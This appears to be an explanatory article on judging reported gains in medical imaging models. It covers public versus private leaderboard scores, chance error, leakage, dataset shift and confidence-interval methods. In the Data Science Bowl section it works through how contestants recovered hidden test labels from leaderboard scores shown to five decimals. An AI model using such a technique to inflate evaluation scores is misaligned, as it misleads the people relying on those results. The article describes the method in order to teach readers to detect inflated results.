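# Public and private test scores in medical imaging, and how to judge a reported gain

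## Public, private and external test sets, and why their scores differ

A medical imaging model is a program that takes a scan, such as an X-ray, an MRI study or an ultrasound frame, and returns a result such as the probability of a disease, an outline around a tumour or a length in millimetres. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, fitting the program to scans that experts have labelled. They then run the model on other labelled scans and compute a score. The same model can get one score on test data whose results its developers saw while building it, another on test data whose results they didn't see, and a third, often lower, on scans from a different hospital. Someone who reads that a new model beats an older one by a point or two needs to know which data produced each score.

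### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definitions to a 1996 textbook by Ripley. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. They use the validation set to make choices that training doesn't settle, such as the size of the network. They use the test set only to measure the finished model's performance.

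The word "validation" causes confusion because in medicine it has long meant the final test, while engineers use it for tuning. Walston and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease in the medical journal JAMA, which used "tuning set" for what engineers call the validation set and "validation set" for what they call the test set. A group that later reproduced the work switched the names back. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a reporting guideline for the field, now discourage the word and recommend "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing". When a paper describes a model as "validated on 500 scans", readers can check whether anyone used results on those scans to choose between versions of the model. If so, the scans were tuning data.

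### Three kinds of test set, and two meanings of "public"

Developers can see their scores on a **public test set** while they are still building the model. Scores on a **private test set** stay hidden until the models are final, and its cases often come from the same pool as the public ones. An **external test set** comes from a hospital, scanner population or period that supplied no training data.

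A test set from many hospitals is not external if the same hospitals supplied the training scans. Daley and Shah (2026), in *Meet the winners of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge*, describe a competition on brain scans from ten French hospital centres. If all ten supplied both training and test scans, the test shows how well a model does at those centres, but not how well it would do elsewhere. Some researchers doubt that later scans from the same hospital count as external, though Walston and colleagues note that the main guidelines accept them.

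"Public" can also mean that anyone can download the data. An **open benchmark** is a dataset whose test images and labels are both free to download. A competition's public test set is usually not an open benchmark, because contestants see their scores but never the labels. Users of an open benchmark can score as many versions of a model as they like without anyone counting the attempts, and they can accidentally train on the test cases.

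A private test set can become public. The Parkinson's competition scored its entries on a hidden set of 524 scans, and the organisers plan to release the dataset as open data. Once the labels are out, a new model's score on those scans will no longer be fairly comparable with the winners' scores. A test set can also become less private gradually, because developers learn a little about the hidden answers from each reported score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning benchmark outside medicine, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

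### How a Kaggle competition works

Many of the paired scores in this field come from Kaggle, a competition platform that started in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard format. The organiser supplies a labelled training set and an unlabelled test set. Kaggle divides the test set into public and private parts and shuffles them together, without revealing which part each case belongs to. Contestants submit predictions for all the cases. Kaggle scores both parts of each submission but shows only the public score, on a live leaderboard. When the competition closes, Kaggle releases the private scores, which determine the final ranking.

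Test procedures vary by competition. In the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 knee MRI competition, contestants submitted code, which had nine hours to score the test studies offline. About 70% of the test set was private, and the final leaderboard listed 6,299 teams, according to *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026). A much smaller muscle ultrasound competition the same autumn had 103 public and 206 private frames. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) explains that Kaggle ranked each team in that competition by the better private score of its selected entries. Even a private score can therefore reflect a little selection.

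What makes the format useful to an outsider is that every submission leaves two scores for one unchanged model.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a model reads 200 scans, 50 of which show the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 40 true positives | 15 false positives |
| Model clears the scan | 10 false negatives | 135 true negatives |

**Sensitivity** is the share of diseased scans that the model flags, here 40/50 = 0.80. **Specificity** is the share of healthy scans that it clears, 135/150 = 0.90. **Accuracy** is the share of all scans that it classifies correctly, 175/200 = 0.875. Accuracy depends on the share of patients who are ill. A model that cleared all 200 scans would find no disease and still have an accuracy of 0.75. If half of the 200 patients were ill, the accuracy of the model in the table would drop from 0.875 to 0.85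 with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

Most models return a probability, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a scan is flagged. **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 50 diseased and 150 healthy scans make 7,500 pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 means that the model scores the diseased scan higher in 6,750 of them, with a tie counting as half.

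The usual measure for outlines is the **Dice score**, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. If the counts in the table are taken as pixels, the model's outline covers 55, the expert's covers 50, and they share 40, so the Dice score is 80/105, or 0.76. The calculation leaves out the 135 pixels outside both outlines, so a large empty background cannot raise the score.

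Whether a model shows a gain can depend on the metric. The Parkinson's competition ranked its entries by log loss, a penalty on predicted probabilities that grows steeply for confident mistakes. The winner scored 0.2532 and the runner-up 0.2731, but with a cut-off of 0.5 they misclassified 57 and 58 of the 524 scans. Daley and Shah put most of the lead down to better-calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match more closely how often the predicted reading is right. Better calibration is a real merit, but the two models are nearly equal for someone who only wants to know how many scans each gets right. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn that researchers often choose metrics that fit the underlying problem badly.

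### Four sources of a gap

Kooklan's first entry to the knee competition had a mean AUC of 0.735 on the public test set and 0.713 on the private test set. Four things can cause a gap like this, and you can't tell which from the two scores alone.

**Chance** always contributes to the difference, because two finite sets of patients are never equally hard. The third-placed model in the Parkinson's competition made 60 errors on 524 scans. If those scans were split at random into a public part of 157 and a private part of 367, 18 of the errors would land in the public part on average, but 15 or 21 would be quite ordinary. With 15, the same model would score 0.90 on the public part and 0.88 on the private part. With 21, it would score 0.87 and 0.89.

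**Adaptive overfitting** comes from choosing or tuning models by their results on the same test set. If a developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best public score, that score reflects both real quality and luck on those particular scans, and the luck does not carry over to new ones. This can happen even if nobody sees the labels. In the ultrasound competition, Kooklan's program added 1.2 degrees to every muscle-fibre angle based on the public scores. Of 20 later corrections, 9 moved the private score in the same direction as the public one, about what chance would give. Adaptive overfitting can also happen without a leaderboard. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, describe "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher keeps adjusting a method until it does well on their own held-out data.

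**Data leakage**, as used from here on, means that information about the test cases reaches the model through the data during development. Tuning to the leaderboard is leakage only in a looser sense, because the information comes through the scores. One common cause of leakage is a patient having scans in both the training and test sets, which can let the model learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease. Data preparation can also cause it. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) illustrates the error of selecting image features on the full dataset before splitting it. Even a careful analyst can find leaks hard to rule out. In the knee competition's files, each of the 4,407 training studies has a different patient number, but Kooklan points out that the anonymisation may have given every study its own number, even when two studies came from the same person.

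**Dataset shift** is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. It can come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients; the ultrasound test frames, for instance, included people with cerebral palsy, and the training frames did not. The shift is more misleading when it involves a **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. Varoquaux and Cheplygina mention chest X-rays of collapsed lungs in which some patients already have a drain in place as treatment. A model that has learned to detect drains will do well on any test set collected the same way but badly on the patients who matter most, those not yet diagnosed.

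### What each kind of test set can expose

| | Chance | Adaptive overfitting | Data leakage | Dataset shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test set or open benchmark alone | only by calculation | no | no | no |
| Private test set, random split of the same pool | yes | yes | not if both parts share the leak | no |
| External test set | only by calculation | yes, mixed with other causes | yes, if its own cases are clean | yes, mixed with other causes |

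The middle row needs the most care because a private test set is weaker evidence than it sounds. A random split gives the public and private parts the same hospitals, scanners and labelling habits. If drains reveal the diagnosis in one part, they also do so in the other, and the two scores agree. Duplicates have the same effect. Kooklan inferred that 140 of the 309 ultrasound test frames came from 28 recordings, five frames each. Assigning frames individually at random would split many of those recordings between the two parts, making the private part less independent of the public one than you would expect from its 206 frames.

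All contestants face the same split, so if the private part happens to be harder than the public part, everyone's score falls, which looks a lot like mass overfitting. One way to tell the two apart is to look at each team's first submission, which the team has had the least opportunity to tune to the public scores. Scores can also differ because the split was not random. In one competition that Roelofs and colleagues examined, on robots detecting surfaces, public and private scores differed widely, and the organisers confirmed that the two parts had not been drawn in the same way.

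External data can reveal a shortcut or a leak that the private test set hides, and scores often fall there. But the drop is a single number, and tuning, leakage, a new scanner, sicker patients and chance in a small sample may all have contributed to it. An external set can also fail to be external if some of its images are in the training data. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) matches internal benchmarks to claims of technical feasibility, external studies to claims of robustness, and prospective evaluation, which follows new patients as they come in, to any claim about clinical use.

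### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and a gain that fails an early one seldom justifies the cost of a later one.

1. Compare the gain with the gap between public and private scores across the submitted models, as Varoquaux and Cheplygina did for eight medical imaging competitions. This takes nothing more than the final leaderboards.
2. Work out the chance error, for each score alone and then for the difference between the two models on the same cases. A gain that chance could easily produce gives no reason to prefer the new model.
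3. Look for tuning to the test set. How many versions did the developers score, and on which data did they choose the final one?
4. Look for leakage. This needs patient identifiers or the images themselves, and it has to come before any outside test, because a leak inflates the score from which people will measure the drop.
5. Run both models on external data. Running only the new one shows whether it still works, and leaves open whether it is still better.
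6. If the scores fall, find the cause. A different mix of patients calls for another remedy than a shortcut does.
7. If the existing data cannot settle the matter, design a test that can, and fix its size and its rules before anyone sees a score.

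## Comparing the gain with the gap between public and private scores

When a leaderboard lists a public and a private score for every entry, readers can see how much the same model's score changes between two sets of test cases. If scores in a contest typically changed by three points, a reported gain of one point on the same data could easily be luck. This check requires scores from the whole field of entries, so a single pair, like the 0.735 and 0.713 from the knee competition, is not enough. The check can be done without images, labels or access to the models.

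### The eight competitions

Varoquaux and Cheplygina ran the check on eight Kaggle competitions in medical imaging, five on diagnosing or detecting disease and three on segmentation (outlining a structure). For each contest, they computed the **evaluation noise**, which is the spread across submitted models of the difference between public and private scores. They also computed the **winner gap**, which is the difference in score between the winner and the model at the top-10% mark. In a contest with 394 finishers, that mark is 39th place.

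Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2021), in *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging*, the preprint of the article, give the steps for four of the contests. They calculated the difference between each model's two scores, then the mean and standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of those differences. They drew the winner gap as a bar next to the distribution of differences. If the bar was smaller than the spread of the distribution, they counted the contest as a case of diminishing returns, in which the best teams' extra effort brought no demonstrable improvement on new data. Six of the eight contests met this criterion.

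| Contest | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | diagnosis | noise larger than winner gap |
| Schizophrenia | diagnosis | noise larger than winner gap |
| Prostate cancer | diagnosis | noise larger than winner gap |
| Intracranial haemorrhage | detection | noise larger than winner gap |
| A fifth contest, not named in the article's text | segmentation, by elimination | noise larger than winner gap |
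| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | segmentation | average drop from public to private larger than winner gap |
| COVID-19 abnormality | detection | winner gap larger than noise |
| Nerve | segmentation | winner gap larger than noise |

The article's text refers to five contests in the first group but names only four. In total, it names all five contests on diagnosis or detection but only two of the three on segmentation, so the missing one must be a segmentation contest. The preprint's second version lists the pneumothorax contest as "lung tumor segmentation".

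A large prize did not guarantee a clear winner. The lung cancer contest offered $1 million, but its winner gap was within the noise, while the nerve contest, with $100,000 and 922 entries, had a winner gap well outside it. All eight contests were over by April 2022, when the article appeared, so the tally describes the models of that time, and models have improved a lot since. But whether a contest can separate its best entries depends on the test set and on how close those entries are, so the figures have to be recomputed for each new contest.

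### Shared shifts and individual luck

The mean and the spread of the differences have to be read separately. Here are two invented contests in which four models have the same public scores.

| Model | Public score | Private score, contest 1 | Private score, contest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Mean change | | −0.03 | 0.00 |
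| Standard deviation of the change | | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In contest 1, every model's score drops by 0.03, three times A's lead over B, but A still leads by 0.01. In contest 2, the average score doesn't change, but D goes from last place to first.

Suppose a model's public score is q + a + e, where q is its real quality, a is the effect of the public cases being easy or hard for every model, and e is the model's own luck on those cases. Its private score is q + b + f, where b and f are the corresponding effects for the private cases. The change from public to private is then (b − a) + (f − e). Subtracting model B's private score from model A's cancels b and leaves the difference in quality plus the difference in f. A false gain can therefore come from individual luck, which the spread of these changes across models measures, but not from a shift that all models share. Tuning to the public test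 set inflates e. This looks like a shared shift if all teams tune to the same degree, and adds to the spread if they don't.

This weakens the verdict on pneumothorax. In the preprint's first version, Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe the differences in that contest as tightly clustered and shifted towards lower private scores, as in contest 1. They attribute the shift to overfitting, which may be right, although harder private cases would produce the same shift. Whatever the cause, public scores in that contest overestimated how the models would do on the private cases. But because the whole field share the loss, it doesn't show that the winner was no better than the model at the top-10% mark. The verdict on lung cancer and schizophrenia is better supported, because the differences there were widely spread and centred on zero, as in contest 2.

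### How large the noise should be before it matters

The spread overstates the error in most comparisons of two private scores, because it includes luck on both the public test set (e) and the private one (f), while the private ranking is affected only by f. If the organisers split the cases at random and each model's luck is independent of the others', the typical error in the difference between two private scores is the spread multiplied by the square root of twice the public share of the test set. This factor is √0.6, or 0.77, when 30% of the cases are public, and 1 when the split is even. Models built in similar ways tend to be lucky on the same cases, which makes the true error smaller still, but measuring how much smaller requires case-by-case results.

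The winner gap is inflated too. Oakden-Rayner (2019) recounts in *AI competitions don't produce useful models* that when a large CT dataset for detecting intracranial haemorrhage came out with a competition in 2019, some people asked how anyone could overfit with a held-out test set. Part of the answer is that the final ranking selects whichever of several hundred entries did best on the private cases, so some of the winner's lead is luck.

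Even when no model is better than any other, the winner gap can almost equal the evaluation noise. If 400 equally good models have private scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of s, the best will score about 3s above their common true value and the 40th about 1.3s above it, so the winner gap will be about 1.7s. With 30% of the cases in the public part, the evaluation noise will be 1.8s. Luck would push the winner gap beyond 1.3 times the noise in only about one such contest in twenty. If the split were even, that threshold would be 1.7 times the noise. I would therefore want a winner gap of about twice the noise before calling it real. The nerve contest probably passes, because the preprint describes its winner gap as much larger than noise could explain. The article's text gives no margin for the COVID-19 contest.

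If the winner gap is within the noise, the safer conclusion is that the test set could not rank the leading models, since such a gap doesn't prove that they are equal. Varoquaux and Cheplygina go further than the data allow in a later essay for the OECD, where they conclude that in most of the contests the top algorithms were not practically better or worse than one another. In their own 2022 article, they warn that a statistically insignificant result doesn't demonstrate the absence of an effect. The winner gap also doesn't measure improvement below the top-10% mark, where a field may have made most of its progress.

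The noise estimate also depends on which entries are included. Suppose that the differences between public and private scores in a contest with 394 entries have a standard deviation of 0.05. If ten of those entries had instead cheated their way to public scores 0.6 better than their private ones, the standard deviation would be about 0.11, so the noise estimate would roughly double even though the honest entries' scores were the same.

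### The 2017 Data Science Bowl

Something close to this happened in the lung cancer contest, the 2017 Data Science Bowl. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, obtained the code of the ten prize-winning teams, reran it and compared the teams' scores. Contestants trained their models on chest CT scans from 1,397 patients, 362 of whom developed lung cancer within a year of the scan. They then had to estimate each new patient's probability of cancer. The public test set had 198 patients and the private one 506. Of 1,972 teams, 394 completed the contest. Kaggle contests usually mix the public and private cases together, but here the organisers released the private scans only after the deadline for submitting models.

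Log loss is the average penalty over all patients, so lower is better. Each patient's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient has cancer, the penalty is 0.11 for a predicted cancer probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 3.00 for 5%. A contestant who answered 50% for everyone would score 0.69. One who answered 26% for everyone, the share of cancers in the training set, would score about 0.57 if the test patients had the same share.

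The winner's private score was 0.39975. The next four teams scored 0.40117, 0.40127, 0.40183 and 0.40409, and the tenth scored 0.44068. If the winning model had given one more cancer patient a 5% chance of cancer instead of 50%, its score would have risen by 2.3/506, or 0.0046, enough to drop it from first place to fifth. A single patient could therefore change the order of the top five. But the improvement from 0.57 to 0.40 is large, and the winner gap leaves out this kind of progress.

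The tenth team scored 0.44 and more than 80 teams scored below 0.60, so the 39th-placed team scored between those two values and the winner gap was between 0.04 and 0.20. In the preprint's first version, the plot of public-private differences for this contest has an axis from −0.75 to 0.75, and the winner gap falls well within the distribution.

**Comparing the two rankings.** Yu and colleagues also asked whether teams that did well on the public test set did well on the private one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the teams' ranks instead of their scores. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of teams and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. In the invented contest 1 above, the correlation is 1. In contest 2,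 the rank differences are 2, 0, 1 and 3, so S is 14 and the correlation is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

Among all the teams that finished the Bowl, the correlation between public and private rank was .23, so public rank was a weak predictor of private rank. In the top ten the correlation was .39, but that figure is very uncertain. If the two rankings were unrelated, ten teams would still show a correlation of .39 or more about one time in eight. Eleven of the top 50 teams, including two in the top ten, had public scores worse than 0.69, the score for answering 50% every time.

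The leaderboard showed log loss to five decimal places. During the contest, one participant worked out how to use those digits to recover every hidden label in the public test set, and shared the method. Several others used it to get perfect public scores.

For example, a contestant could submit 50% for 195 of the 198 patients, so that their contribution to the score is known whatever their labels are. For the other three, the contestant submits 45%, 40% and 31%. Compared with the score if all three were healthy, cancer in the first patient adds 0.001, in the second 0.002 and in the third 0.004. If the leaderboard score is 0.005 higher, the first and third patients have cancer and the second doesn't, because no other combination gives that sum. With more extreme probabilities, five decimal places are enough to identify the labels of about a dozen patients in one submission, so fewer than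 twenty submissions would reveal the labels of the whole public test set.

This method could affect only the public scores, because nobody had the private scans before the deadline. A very low public score might reflect a good model or a list of recovered labels.

The cause of the weak correlation remains unclear, but at least three things could have produced it. The public test set was small, so the correlation could have been weak by chance. Tuning and label recovery could also have weakened it, because they improved some teams' public scores without improving their models. The third possible cause is dataset shift. The private scans were newer and of higher quality, with thinner slices, so a model that suited the older scans might not have suited these. Yu and colleagues also matched the scores by team, so a team's public score may not always have come from its final model.

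All of these would change the ranking, and the two lists of scores don't show how much each contributed. The average change, which was close to zero, doesn't separate them either. Easier private scans could have raised scores by as much as overfitting lowered them, although Varoquaux and Cheplygina concluded from this average in their preprint that there was no overfitting to the public data. To separate the causes, the organisers would have needed further data, such as a random sample of the older scans kept back until the end. A model that did well on those and badly on the newer scans would suggest dataset shift. One that did badly on both, after a good public score, would suggest tuning or label recovery, provided the sample was large enough to make chance unlikely.

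### Running the check on another leaderboard

The check takes an hour or so with a spreadsheet, for any contest that publishes both scores.

1. Find out how the organisers divided the test set and how many cases are in each part. If the split wasn't random, the spread may include dataset shift as well as chance.
2. Download the public and private scores, and match them by submission if the platform allows it, otherwise by team.
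3. Subtract each public score from its private score. For measures such as log loss, where lower is better, reverse the sign so that a positive difference always means a better private result.
4. Remove entries that do worse than a constant guess and entries with implausibly good public scores. If you then want only the stronger models, choose them by their average score over the two parts, weighted by the number of cases. Choosing by private score would favour entries that were lucky on the private cases. Repeat the calculation with a wider and a narrower selection, and if the answer changes, report both.
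5. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the differences. The mean shows how far to discount public scores in this contest, and it plays no part in comparing two models.
6. For two models chosen in advance, multiply the standard deviation by the square root of twice the public share, and compare the reported gain with the result. For a contest winner, compare the winner gap with twice the unadjusted standard deviation.

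Suppose a contest scored by AUC has 30% of its cases in the public part, and the differences between public and private scores have a mean of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.010. A paper reports that its model beats an earlier entry by 0.006 on the private cases. The typical error in this comparison is 0.77 × 0.010, or about 0.008. The gain is smaller than that, so there is no good reason to believe it from the leaderboard alone. If the two models are very similar, a case-by-case comparison might still find a real difference. A gain of 0.020 would be about two and a half times the typical error, which is large enough to justify the later checks.

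## Working out how far a single score moves by chance

Most papers have no leaderboard and report one score on one test set, so the reader has to work out how much that score might have differed with other patients of the same kind. For accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, the reader needs only the score and the number of cases it was calculated from.

### From the number of cases to a margin

Suppose a model is right on a share p of all patients of a certain kind. Each test case scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is p. A case lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent cases add, so the number of right answers among n cases has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that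 number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the **standard error**, the typical chance error in the score.

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a model with a true accuracy of 90% and a test set of 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.09/500), or 0.013, so that range is 90% plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points.

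| Test cases | 95% margin at 80% accuracy | 95% margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14.3 points | ±10.7 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±3.5 | ±2.6 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 | ±1.3 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Nobody knows p, so people put the observed score in its place and call the result a 95% confidence interval. This is the Wald interval, which works badly for small test sets and for scores near 100%. For a model that gets 27 of 30 cases right, it runs from 79% to 101%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p now standing for the observed score and z = 1.96, its ends are (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), which gives 74% to 97% for the same model.

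When one model is scored on two independent test sets, the variances of the two scores add. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), which is 1.4 times the standard error of either score when the sets are the same size.

### The schizophrenia MRI contest

In a 2014 contest, one of eight in Varoquaux and Cheplygina's comparison, contestants had to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people using features computed from brain MRI. There were 144 subjects: 86 for training, 30 in the public test set and 28 in the private one. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the difference between the public and private scores is √(0.16 × (1/30 + 1/28)), or 0.105. Even without tuning, leakage or shift, the two scores can differ by about 21 percentage points in either direction at the 95% level.

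*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) plots the differences between public and private scores for the contest's entries. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie about 15 points either side of zero. The formula gives 17 points for those percentiles, so chance is enough to explain the spread. The spread also leaves out any luck that all entries share. Varoquaux suggests that the error in one score is half as large as the error in the difference. If the two scores' errors are independent, the error in the difference should be divided by 1.4 instead of 2, which gives about 11 points for a single score.

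Varoquaux calls these scores accuracies, but the contest used AUC, which needs a different formula. The usual one, by Hanley and McNeil, starts from the AUC, A, and the numbers of diseased and healthy cases, d and h:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (dh)

Q₁ is the probability that two random diseased cases both score above one random healthy case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random diseased case scores above two random healthy cases. If the case scores aren't available, the standard approximations are Q₁ ≈ A/(2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A²/(1 + A). With a true AUC of 0.80 and equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, the contest's two scores could differ by about 23 points in either direction.

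The winning entry came close to that limit. The winner's poster, *The 10th Annual MLSP Competition*, reports an AUC of 0.705 on the public test set and 0.928 on the private one, and attributes the difference to the small test set. That is plausible, especially since luck on the private cases makes an entry more likely to win. Anyone relying on the public score would probably have discarded the best entry, but the winner had chosen the model by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest.

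### Why the number of diseased cases matters most

Healthy cases don't enter into sensitivity, so n in the formula is the number of diseased cases alone. These are the margins for the 200 scans used earlier to define the measures:

| Measure | Cases behind it | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 200 | 0.875 | ±4.6 points |
| Specificity | 150 healthy | 0.90 | ±4.8 |
| Sensitivity | 50 diseased | 0.80 | ±11.1 |
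| AUC | 50 diseased, 150 healthy | 0.90 | ±5.9 |

Adding a thousand healthy scans would make the estimate of specificity more precise but wouldn't improve the estimate of sensitivity. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 diseased cases. If one patient in fifty has the disease and patients are included without selection, the test set needs about 12,300 scans.

AUC uses both groups, but the smaller one usually limits its precision. Hou, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, used mammograms from 700 women with an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer to try to predict which of them would turn out to have invasive cancer at surgery. They randomly assigned 400 women to training and 300 to testing, trained and tested a model, and repeated the whole procedure dozens of times. The test AUC of one type of model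 ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. Only 49 of the 300 test cases had invasive cancer. For a true AUC of 0.66, the formula above gives a margin of about 9 points either way, which is wider than the range they saw.

Hou and colleagues retrained the model for every split, so some of the variation comes from the training data. They also found that splits with better cross-validation results in training tended to give worse test results. This is expected when both sets come from one small pool, since easy cases that land in one are missing from the other. The group's earlier study had reported an AUC of 0.71 from a single split, where the test result was unexpectedly better than the training result. Cross-validation over all 700 women gave 0.658.

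### Several images of one patient

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Two ultrasound frames from the same recording are not independent, because an unusual muscle that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The second frame then adds little information about how the model does on other people.

Having m images per patient multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the model's successes on two images of the same patient. With 500 images from 100 patients, five each, and an accuracy of 90%, an r of 0.5 triples the variance and raises the margin from 2.6 to 4.6 points. If the model always gets either all or none of a patient's images right, r is 1, the test is only as precise as one with 100 independent cases, and the margin is 5.9 points.

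For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, tested on 100 independent cases, the 5th and 95th percentiles of measured accuracy should lie about 7 points from the true value. In real brain imaging data, cross-validation was off by at least 10 points. Varoquaux gives correlation between cases as one of the reasons for these larger errors.

If the model's users want one answer per patient, the simplest remedy is to combine each patient's images into one result and count patients. Otherwise, the **bootstrap** can produce an interval without anyone having to estimate r. It imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one, and the draws have to be of whole patients:

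1. Group the stored results by patient. The model itself doesn't need to run again.
2. Draw patients at random, putting each one back after it is drawn, until there are as many as in the original test set. In a draw of 100 from 100 patients, about 37 won't appear, and others will appear two or three times.
3. Compute the score on all images of the drawn patients. A patient who came up twice counts twice.
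4. Repeat this 9,999 times and sort the scores. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

This version is called the percentile bootstrap. Drawing single images instead of patients would treat the 500 images as 500 people and make the interval too narrow. With 1,000 cases, a laptop takes about five seconds to compute the interval for accuracy and 23 seconds for AUC.

### Which intervals can be trusted

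An interval can miss the true value. Its **coverage** is the share of repeated samples in which it contains that value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Its **width** is the distance between its two ends, so a margin of 0.05 either way gives a width of 0.10. A method with poor coverage makes scores look more certain than they are. An interval with excellent coverage may still be too wide to be useful.

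In 2026, researchers measured both in a large simulation for medical imaging. They used existing results from 19 models on each of 12 segmentation tasks and another 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks. Measuring coverage requires a known true value, so for each model and task they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of each size from that distribution and used every method to compute an interval for each set. Test set sizes ranged from 10 to 250 cases in most runs, and up to 1,000 or more in some classification runs.

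| Measure | Cases for at least 92.5% coverage | Cases for a width of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score | about 25 | about 250 |
| AUC | about 25 | more than 1,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| Average distance between outlines | about 75 | not comparable, as it is a length |

These are typical values, and individual models differed a lot. A quarter of the segmentation models reached a width of 0.05 with fewer than 50 cases. Classification needs more cases because each one contributes only a right or wrong answer, while a Dice score summarizes thousands of pixels. Distances between outlines need more cases than Dice scores before their coverage is right, probably because a few very bad outlines can shift the average a lot.

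How a metric averages over classes also matters. Ordinary accuracy pools all cases (micro-averaging). Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each class (macro-averaging), so a class with five cases counts as much as one with five hundred. Accuracy reached 94% coverage with about 50 cases, and balanced accuracy needed three times as many.

Several methods did badly:

- The "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the percentile interval around the observed score, had the worst coverage in most settings.
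- The BCa bootstrap, a corrected version of the percentile method, was often the best for means but failed for medians, where its coverage got worse as the test set grew. It is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so people may use it without having chosen it.
- The Wald interval had poor coverage, as expected.
- Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which come with a mathematical guarantee for any sample size, were typically about three times as wide as the alternatives.

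The percentile bootstrap performed best across settings, though its intervals were too narrow in very small samples. With 10 cases, bootstrap intervals for a mean Dice score contained the true value 88 to 89% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary t interval, which is the mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For accuracy, the Wilson interval was better than any bootstrap interval up to about 25 cases.

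The worst failures in classification came mostly from unbalanced data. In one task, 98% of the cases belonged to a single class, and several models had an accuracy of 98%. With 50 test cases, fewer than 60% of their percentile intervals contained the true accuracy. This happened because such a model has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 cases, and when it makes none, every bootstrap draw scores 100% and the interval has zero width.

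The researchers turned the results into a decision tree. The user goes through the type of task, the way of averaging, the metric and the number of cases, in that order, to reach one or more interval methods. The researchers passed a method for a given setting if its typical coverage was at least 92% and its coverage in the worst ordinary cases was at least 90%. If it met only the first threshold, they gave it a warning, and if its typical coverage was below 92%, they rejected it. They don't present the tree as an official recommendation, which they think would need a panel of experts. Most readers can use the percentile bootstrap, or the t or Wilson interval when there are fewer than about 50 cases.

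### Recovering an interval that a paper doesn't give

Few papers give a confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) found them in 11 of 133 papers on 3D segmentation published in three journals in 2022. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the field's main conference. Of these, 83% claimed to beat the state of the art, but only one gave confidence intervals, and more than half gave no measure of variability.

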